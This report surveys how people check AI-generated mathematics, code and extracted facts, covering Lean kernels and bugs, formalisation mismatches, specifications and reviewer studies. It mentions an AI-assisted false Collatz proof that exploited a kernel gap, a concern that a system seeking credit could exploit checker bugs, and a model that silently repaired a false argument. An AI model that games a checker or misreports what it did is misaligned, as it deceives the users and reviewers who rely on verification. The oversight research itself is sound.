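Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four tests to 26 Lean files that support claims on its own website. Six kernels accepted all the files. With the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled and the printed list of axioms grew for eight theorems, although neither the files nor the meaning of the theorems had changed. The most common fault, which no kernel can find, was overstatement on the site's pages, where thirteen statements claimed more than the files proved. These results come from one site's audit of its own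 work.

### Comparator challenges

A tool called comparator automates much of this work. Someone writes a *challenge* file containing the theorem statement without a proof, and the AI system's proof goes in a separate *solution* file. A short settings file, shown in the instructions on Reservoir (Lean's package index), specifies the theorems to compare, the permitted axioms and whether to run a second kernel. Comparator checks that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file using only those axioms. The reviewer reads the challenge file and can ignore the solution, even if it runs to millions of lines.

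This separation is useful because Lean code can mislead a reader, for example by changing what a familiar symbol means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends comparator for any proof that might be. A Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive argues that challenge files should avoid imports from outside Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target.

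Comparator can't check whether the challenge file matches the paper. The Lean file for Lech's conjecture is a comparator challenge, and it states the corollary. A solution could pass every automatic test and still leave the conjecture unchecked. A person therefore has to compare the challenge with the theorem in the paper, preferably someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

### Bugs in the kernel

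The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance, which passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a gap in the official kernel, which did not check certain arguments in complicated definitions. Within days, another user had used the same gap to write a short proof of a contradiction. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a bug of this kind could in principle support any false theorem.

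In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), reports that the Lean team proposed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. Kumar's false proof had also passed a week-old version of Nanoda because of an unrelated bug, which Nanoda's developers had already fixed. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, since the false proof needed a different bug in each, but that users must keep both kernels up to date.

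Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less convinced that independent checkers help. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares the extra checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. That is a fair reading of the record, but the lack of such cases doesn't show that a second kernel is useless. Known kernel errors are rare, so there have been few chances to catch one, and an up-to-date nanoda did contain the check that the official kernel lacked.

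A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the kernel can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless that set theory is itself contradictory. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's code. It does not cover the compiler and other software that run con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so there is a small risk that a bug in the official kernel let a mistake through.

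This extra assurance takes little computing time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with major consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people rushing to check the proof turned to the new con-leche kernel.

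Breitner has not seen an AI system exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. It is still reasonable to worry that one might, because strong models are now good at finding such bugs, and a system that gets credit only when Lean accepts its output might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Checking the proof with several current kernels is an easy precaution, but it won't help if the theorem statement is wrong.

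### A checked theorem with an unchecked argument

Checking whether a written proof is right is a different problem from checking whether the theorem is true, as *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows with examples. The simplest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a false proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The first factor, x − 1, is also negative whenever x is below 1. They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative because a square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for the values in question. Lean accepted the result.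 The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the submitted argument is still wrong, and someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might believe that the argument had passed.

A faithful translation of the false argument would not compile, so the model had no reliable way to satisfy both parts of the request. Silently repairing the argument helps a user who wants the theorem but misleads one who wants the argument checked. A model could serve both users by reporting the change.

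Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published a paper and a Lean formalisation. The proof shows that a smooth flow, under suitable external forces, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper, about an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction, bounds the first m derivatives of the output in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result requires the first m + 5 derivatives of the input.

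The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which here is a pair of whole numbers of overall size |k|. Four facts give the paper's bound:

- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about 1/|k|^(m+4).
- Undoing the derivative multiplies that size by at most about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of the output multiplies it by at most about |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³.
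- The number of frequencies of size close to s grows in proportion to s, so the waves at that size contribute about s × 1/s³ = 1/s², and adding this up over all s gives a finite total.

With m + 3 derivatives, the contribution would be 1/s, which sums to infinity, so four extra derivatives are the fewest that work with this method. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs a fifth. Its lemma assumes more about F and is therefore weaker.

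This mismatch doesn't indicate an error in the paper, since the calculation supports the stronger bound, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof of the final theorem uses only the weaker lemma, so Lean never checked the stronger one. In a second example, a bound on a term involving the fluid's pressure, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both formula and method. The paper relies on a theorem from earlier literature that the Lean proof does not use.

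Bastounis and colleagues call comparing the two versions by hand "delicate and highly time consuming". When they pointed GPT-6 Astra Ultra at each passage and asked for discrepancies, it found them in just over three minutes. AI can therefore help locate mismatches, but a person still has to confirm them, and two confirmed examples are not enough to estimate how many others the paper contains.

Bastounis and colleagues concede that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they object to treating it as a check of the written proof, which they think still needs ordinary peer review. By Eigner and colleagues' distinction, the formalisation is faithful to the statement but, in these passages, not to the argument.

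### Why faithful translation has no general solution

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic formalisation. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomial equations, each involving a number n and several unknowns. For one of them, the textbook defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and gives the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

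The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if N exists. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n, y = 0 is a solution for every n, so N and r do not exist. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. However, a natural way to define N in Lean uses a function that returns 0 when there is no smallest number. Lean then sets N to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and the proof compiles.

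They prove that no program can decide, for every equation with nine or more unknowns besides n, whether N exists. Confirming that N exists requires finding an n for which the equation has no solution, and no general method can tell whether such an equation has a solution. Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) could not decide in every case whether N exists. They construct still harder questions by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists". They conclude that no translator can always produce either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists.

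This limit applies to handling every possible text and matters less for checking any particular paper. A mathematician who defines N normally has to show that it exists, and a cautious translator could require that proof and report when it can't find one. It would leave some sound texts untranslated, but it would not have to invent a value. Human reviewers have no general method for deciding these questions either. The theorem rules out a perfect translator that always gives a definite answer, but it allows one that sometimes reports that it can't decide.

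Practical failures have had much simpler causes than undecidability. In the spring of 2026, Meta researchers announced that their system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean had checked. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Lean users who read the output were far more critical, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. For one book, the researchers reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find an accurate one. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. McCarthy's and Nugent's comments cover only parts of the project.

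### Two kinds of reader, and papers people can read

How much a reviewer can skip therefore depends on what they want. A mathematician who needs only the final theorem, perhaps as a step in another proof, can check the formal statement and its definitions and let several kernels check the rest. For the August release, this meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Lean gives no such help to a mathematician who wants to reuse the Navier-Stokes paper's m + 4 bound, a student who wants to learn the method, or a journal editor deciding whether the exposition is sound. They need a written argument they can follow, or a formalisation that follows it step by step.

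Many mathematicians care most about the argument. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medalists in September 2026, that describes problem-solving as only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". An AI-written Lean proof may settle a question without adding much understanding or insight.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study addressed both kinds of reader a week before the October release. Its guidance, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group opposes testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, but advises laboratories that do it anyway. It says a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish and explain it in the usual way. If nobody yet understands the result, the laboratory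 should formalise the proof as far as possible, supply a comparator challenge file and state clearly what remains unformalised. The group would also like machine-readable links between the written and formal versions, which would make mismatches like the one in the Navier-Stokes paper easier to find.

OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice. The October release followed it only in part:

| The group's recommendation | The October release |
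|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | OpenAI did so for ten results |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | 42% of top-line results had a complete Lean certificate |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |

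The group also asked laboratories to write for human readers, with friendly introductions, precise statements and citations of earlier ideas. It complained that "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" make some papers "virtually incomprehensible", and asked laboratories to fix such problems before release instead of leaving them to mathematicians. In its October announcement, OpenAI promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, and money for workshops where mathematicians could work through the major results. Until mathematicians have done that work, a reader who needs the argument may have to reconstruct much of it, even when Lean has confirmed the theorem.

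## AI-written code: tests, stated properties and proofs

Most people who ask for a program want it to do a job and don't need to understand how it works, like a mathematician who needs a theorem but not its proof. They can leave the code unread if a shorter text states what the program must do and a tool confirms that the program does it.

An AI system can deliver three kinds of check with a program. An *example test* gives one input and the output it should produce. A *property-based test* gives a rule that the output must obey for every valid input, and a tool checks the rule on many generated inputs. A *machine-checked proof* shows that the program obeys the rule on every valid input. The full set of rules is the program's *specification*, an exact statement of what it should achieve. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) places these checks on a scale, where stronger guarantees require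 fuller specifications and more elaborate tools. The scale also includes runtime checks, which test each real output against a rule while the program is in use.

### Three checks on a sorting function

Suppose an AI system writes a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. An example test might check that the function turns (3, 1, 2, 1) into (1, 1, 2, 3). Anyone can confirm that the expected output is right, but a function that returned (1, 1, 2, 3) for every input would also pass.

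A property-based test could check that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to introduce Hypothesis, a testing library for Python. By default, Hypothesis generates 100 lists, which can be empty or contain repeated or negative numbers. If the function fails on one of them, Hypothesis looks for a smaller list that also makes it fail, to give the programmer a simple case to study.

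As Naziri and colleagues point out, a function that loses some of the numbers can still pass this test. It could even return an empty list every time, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. A second rule prevents this by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing exactly as often as before. The table applies three possible rules to four outputs for the input (3, 1, 2, 1).

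| Output | In order? | Same values, ignoring repeats? | Exact rearrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| (1, 2, 3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (3, 1, 2, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |

The middle rule is easy to confuse with the last one, but even combined with the order rule it accepts (1, 2, 3), which is missing a 1. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) includes the middle rule as an example of a useful property in its instructions for an AI testing agent. The rule is true of sorting and can catch bugs, but it doesn't fully specify the task.

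If a sorting function's output must be in order and must be an exact rearrangement of the input, only one output is correct for any list of numbers. A reviewer can therefore read these two short rules instead of the code, however long it is. However, testing the code on 100 generated inputs has a 99.4% chance of finding a bug that affects one generated input in 20, but only a 9.5% chance of finding one that affects one in 1,000.

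A proof covers every input. Suppose a sorting function inserts each number into its place in a new list. The proof has to show that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order, and that it adds that number and changes nothing else. The new list starts empty and therefore in order, so after every insertion it is in order and contains exactly the numbers inserted so far, however long the input is. In Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, programmers write the required properties next to the code and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Lean's kernel can also check proofs about programs.

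The main remaining risk is a missing rule. If the function sorts a list of customer records by age, the two rules allow customers of the same age to appear in any order. A user who wanted them to stay in alphabetical order would need a third rule. The two rules also don't limit the function's running time. The function could therefore be useless to this user even with a correct proof that it obeys both rules.

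### Bugs that thin tests miss

HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that researchers often use to compare AI models, originally had an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra test inputs, and used it to build a version with about 80 times as many tests. Many AI-written solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pass rates of 26 models fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the measure. Those models are long out of date, but the original tests were weak regardless of the model. When Tanaka and colleagues ran the fuller tests on HumanEval's own 164 reference solutions, 21 failed.

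They then used 16 of those faulty solutions to compare two kinds of AI-written test. Example tests and property-based tests each caught 11 of the 16 bugs. Together they caught 13, because each kind caught two bugs that the other missed. Sixteen problems are too few to show which method is better in general. The researchers also threw out incorrect tests before counting, so the results leave out the false alarms that a reviewer would have to deal with.

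Maaz and colleagues measured how often their AI agent's bug reports were false alarms. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, worked out properties the code should have, tested them, and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that an AI model had scored highest, and judged 28 of them valid. Each report cost $5.56, so each valid one cost about $10. In one case, the agent tested a function that calculates the date of Easter against the seemingly safe rule that Easter falls on a Sunday, and found years in which the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar.

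Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three, and most of the rest were awaiting a response. For 78% of the tests, the rule for what counts as a right result came from the program's documentation. Specialised testing tools exercised more of the code in the compilers and one of the databases, but they mainly look for crashes. Most of the agent's bugs were wrong results, which a test can find only if it has such a rule. The study used established programs, so it doesn't show how often such tests catch errors in newly written AI code.

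When software is too complicated to specify in a few rules, developers can instead write a second, simpler program and compare the outputs of the two. In a talk in May 2026, De Moura described how Amazon Web Services does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. A model of Cedar written in Lean is about a tenth the size of the production code, and about 100 million random tests compare their outputs every night. A reviewer can study the smaller program and use the test results as evidence of whether the larger one behaves the same way.

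### Using tests to settle what the user meant

A request can have more than one reasonable meaning. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list (1, 2, 3, 2, 4). The user may want one copy of each number, which gives (1, 2, 3, 4), or only the numbers that appear once, which gives (1, 3, 4). An AI system that picks one meaning without asking can write a program that works correctly but doesn't do what the user wanted.

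TiCoder, a system developed by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, asks the user to judge specific tests. It generates several candidate programs and several tests, runs every test on every program, and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. Each test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If two programs pass a test and three fail, the test scores 2/3. If all five pass, it scores 0, because the user's answer wouldn't help to choose between them. The user marks the highest-scoring test as right or wrong, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

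*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. Each did three tasks, each with a different version of the assistant. They saw AI-written programs and had to pick the correct one or say that none was correct.

| What the programmer did first | Correct choices | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
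|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all five programs shown) | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Marked two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Typed the expected output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Of the differences in accuracy and time, only the increase in accuracy from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Both TiCoder versions significantly reduced the mental load that people reported. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from having fewer programs to read, since answering the tests correctly removed one or two of the wrong ones.

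The study also found that users can get a test's answer wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for (1, 2, 4, 6) is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip a test they are unsure about.

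A few questions can be enough, at least for short problems. In benchmark runs reported in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of problems and 1.5 on another to find a test that matched the intended behaviour.

### Can programmers judge a stated rule?

Judging a rule requires thinking about every case it covers, rather than the single case in an example. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer judged whether AI-written rules about the outputs of short functions were correct. About half the rules were wrong.

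The programmers accepted 74% of the correct rules but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better. People who rejected an incorrect rule took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the rule, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation, but more confident than with none.

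In the most extreme case, the function returned the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4), it correctly returned (1). The wrong rule kept the repeats from the first list, so it required (1, 1). Only 10% of those who saw this rule rejected it.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a reviewer can read two short rules instead of the code. However, every wrong rule in the experiment was wrong because it rejected some correct outputs. A reviewer can often find this fault by running the rule on a few outputs known to be correct. In the example above, the lists (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4) expose it.

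A rule that is too weak is harder to notice because correct outputs always pass it. The programmers also rated how completely each rule described its function. For the correct rules, these ratings correlated at only 0.18 with a separate measure of how many bugs each rule could catch.

Lahiri describes an automatic test for weak rules. The test takes correct input-output pairs, changes the outputs to make them wrong, and measures how many of the wrong outputs the rule rejects. In the sorting table, the order rule alone rejects only one of the three wrong outputs, while the order and exact-rearrangement rules together reject all three.

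This test found a flaw in a specification that GPT-4 had written in Dafny for the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it accepts an empty list for any input, as the order rule for sorting does. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The test's usefulness depends on which wrong outputs it uses, and Lahiri notes that these should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

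### Proofs are now cheap when the specification is given

*VERINA* (2025) and CLEVER are benchmarks that require a model to produce code, a specification and a proof in Lean. Many other benchmarks for AI-written code with proofs supply the specification, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) shows, so they don't test whether a model can work out what the user wants.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether models can write verified code from a formal specification. On a set of 157 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 76.4% in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested writing the code, the specification and the proof separately, on about 1,000 competitive programming problems in Rust. The best model wrote correct code from a description 97.51% of the time, a correct specification 57.16% of the time, and a valid proof 13.82% of the time. It completed all three steps for only 6.76%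 of the problems.

Five months later, proof was no longer the obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the benchmark's code and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model was newer than those in the original test, which allowed only one attempt. It could make up to 40 official attempts per theorem and revise its proof after each one. They also gave it the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus, with up to ten attempts each. It solved 49, but only 18 of them on the first attempt. It may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but there were no Lean proofs of the theorems for it to copy.

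Serbanuta and colleagues had rewritten the specifications, so they also had to check that the meaning hadn't changed. They confirmed 658 of the 1,007 by running the new versions on correct and deliberately altered outputs. An AI agent reviewed the rest, though only a sample of some groups, and found no errors.

Specifications are not always much shorter than the code. In one problem, the program must reverse the digits of a whole number and return 0 if the result is too large for the computer's number format. Its specification defines the right answer with a second digit-reversing function, which is about as long as the program. The proof still guarantees that the two agree on every input, but a reviewer saves little reading.

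### Proofs of the wrong specification

Experts who write specifications by hand also make mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems audit CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications. They concluded that 80 were flawed, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

Many of the errors were slips in the Lean code. In 15 problems, the specification used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, the correct rule for a function that finds the largest number in a list might be "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number". If the rule is instead "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number", no program can satisfy it on an empty list. Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the task description. Thirteen more were sound, but the descriptions allowed another reasonable reading.

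Trying to prove the programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 produced programs with valid proofs for 34 of the others. This happened more often when the flaw weakened the specification, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

The reported share of "verified" programs can be even less informative. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no rule about their output. Dafny still checked other things about those programs, such as whether they would finish running, but not whether their answers were right.

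Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to have such a rule and to connect it to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A weak specification is one possible cause. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 meets it, even though the correct answer for (5, 3, 7) is 7. A reviewer can guard against this by also running verified code on ordinary example tests, as *AxDafny* (2026) does.

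### When the tests repeat the code's mistake

AI systems often write the tests as well as the code. If a model takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, it may write a test that expects (1, 2, 3, 4) for Lahiri's list. The code then passes the test, and a proof based on the same misreading would succeed too.

The risk is greater when the model sees faulty code while writing the tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty Java function that compared two pieces of text using a built-in comparison that mishandled one case. The model treated this behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it, so fixing the bug would make the test fail.

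Models also make mistakes when they write tests from a description alone. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests written by GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and found that 89% of the incorrect tests on HumanEval had a valid input but the wrong expected output. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the result suggests letting the AI choose the inputs and getting the expected outputs from another source.

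The best protection is a *derived check*, which tests a property that any correct answer must have. That property comes from the task, not from the AI's reasoning. The two sorting rules are derived checks because anyone who knows what sorting means can write them without seeing the code. For other programs, the property could come from a written requirement, a published standard or an older program that already works, but not from a summary of the code. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that replacing the code with an AI-written description of it can change the tests, but the description still comes from the code.

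Using a second model to write the tests may catch some mistakes, but two models can misread an ambiguous request in the same way. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests asking the user when the expected behaviour is unclear and keeping the answers with the tests. It also calls for research on whether a few targeted questions work as well as having the user approve every test.

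### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even good tests leave out things that matter to a program's maintainers. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI systems fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on each *patch*, or proposed code change. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to judge whether they would accept 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which patches AI had written.

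The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so some disagreement is normal. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the AI systems scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

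Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these failures. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those faults make the code harder to change, but tests of a program's behaviour can't detect them.

The AI systems had only one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas a human programmer normally would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests can also be too strict, because tests written for one change may reject other valid solutions. METR found little sign of this when maintainers looked at a small set of patches that had failed the grader. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues.

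METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took but did not report the results. Other recent evidence about review time is indirect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time before a project accepted an AI agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Human-written changes took longer throughout. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how much work the reviewers did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers are making fewer comments per line of code. They may be reading less carefully, but the changes may also be longer or contain fewer problems.

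*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight activities from 1 (most time spent) to 8 (least). Running the code had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Reviewers thus seem to give more priority to checking whether the code works when AI wrote it. Well-chosen tests could save them some of that effort, but these rankings show only how reviewers divide their time, and none of these studies measured review time with and without property-based tests or proofs.

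## Source passages and explanations: checking facts extracted by AI

Researchers have measured how long people take to check facts that an AI system extracted from documents, and how many errors they catch. A scientist might ask an AI tool to read 200 papers and fill in a table with each study's location, method and main finding. Lawyers use similar tools to pull details from large collections of documents. Programs that check such facts automatically have had mixed success, and policies on AI use in law, research and healthcare often make the person using the tool responsible for accuracy, so that person has to compare the entries with the documents. To speed this up, a tool can attach evidence to each entry, such as a link to the document, the passages that seem most relevant, or an AI-written explanation of why the entry is right.

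### Articles, passages and explanations compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested these kinds of evidence on 162 people. Each person judged whether 15 AI-generated answers were correct. Each of three news articles about threatened animals had five answers: where the reported study took place, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

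The AI model that extracted the answers had made no mistakes, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong answers, which they edited to match the right ones in format and detail. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For an article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the right location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada. Other errors were harder to spot. For the main finding, the right answer was that feeding predators had reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%, while the wrong answer included a 70% drop in predator sightings.

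The researchers divided people into three groups of 54. The first had the full article as a searchable PDF. The second saw only three paragraphs from the article, picked by a standard keyword search using the question and the AI's answer. The third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| Average result | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
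| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

All the differences in time were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. People who saw explanations needed little more than half the time and were nearly as accurate, but they accepted too many answers. They accepted 86.5%, although only about 70% of all the answers were right.

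### The errors that similar accuracy hid

Overall accuracy depends on both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The paper does not report detection rates separately, so the ones here are calculated from its published averages.

Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of right answers that people accept, and d the error detection rate. Then:

- accuracy: A = (1 − w)·c + w·d
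- acceptance: a = (1 − w)·c + w·(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c and leaves A − a = w·(2d − 1), so

d = 1/2 + (A − a)/(2w).

With w = 0.3, the detection rate for people with the full article is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or about 74%. The same calculation gives about 81% for passages and 41% for explanations. Putting d back into the equation for accuracy shows that people accepted about 91% of the right answers with the full article, 84% with passages and 98% with explanations. For 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, this means:

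| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |

People with explanations missed three times as many errors as people with passages, but they rejected ten fewer right answers. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Comparing accuracy could be even more misleading with a more accurate AI. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people's rates stayed the same, those with explanations would judge 95% of answers correctly and those with passages only 84%, even though those with explanations would still miss most of the errors.

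Irons and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and their statistical tests are consistent with the calculation. People with explanations did significantly worse than people with the full article, by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than people with passages, by 1.78. The calculated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, respectively. They report no significant difference between passages and the full article on wrong answers, so the calculated seven-point gap may be due to chance.

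The calculation is approximate because the 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the true share of wrong answers were between 27% and 33%, each detection rate would change by less than four percentage points. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this share, w, because the formula gives a detection rate below one half whenever people accept more answers than they judge correctly.

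The people who missed these errors were largely unaware of it. They were as confident as the others, and they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the passages or the article. However, they trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the others did, although its answers were equally accurate in every group.

Whether to check answers with source passages or explanations depends on how much harm an error would do. For every 100 answers, people using passages would take about 13 minutes longer than people using explanations, catch 12 more errors and wrongly reject ten more correct answers. That is worthwhile for a dataset that other scientists will reuse, since about 21% of the answers that people accepted with explanations were wrong, compared with 9% with passages. It may not be worthwhile for a rough survey.

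### Simple facts and summaries

The results also depended on the kind of answer. Irons and colleagues compared simple answers, such as a location, with synthesised answers (lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal). Accuracy on simple answers did not differ significantly between the groups. On synthesised answers, the full-article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. The full-article group also scored higher than the passage group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

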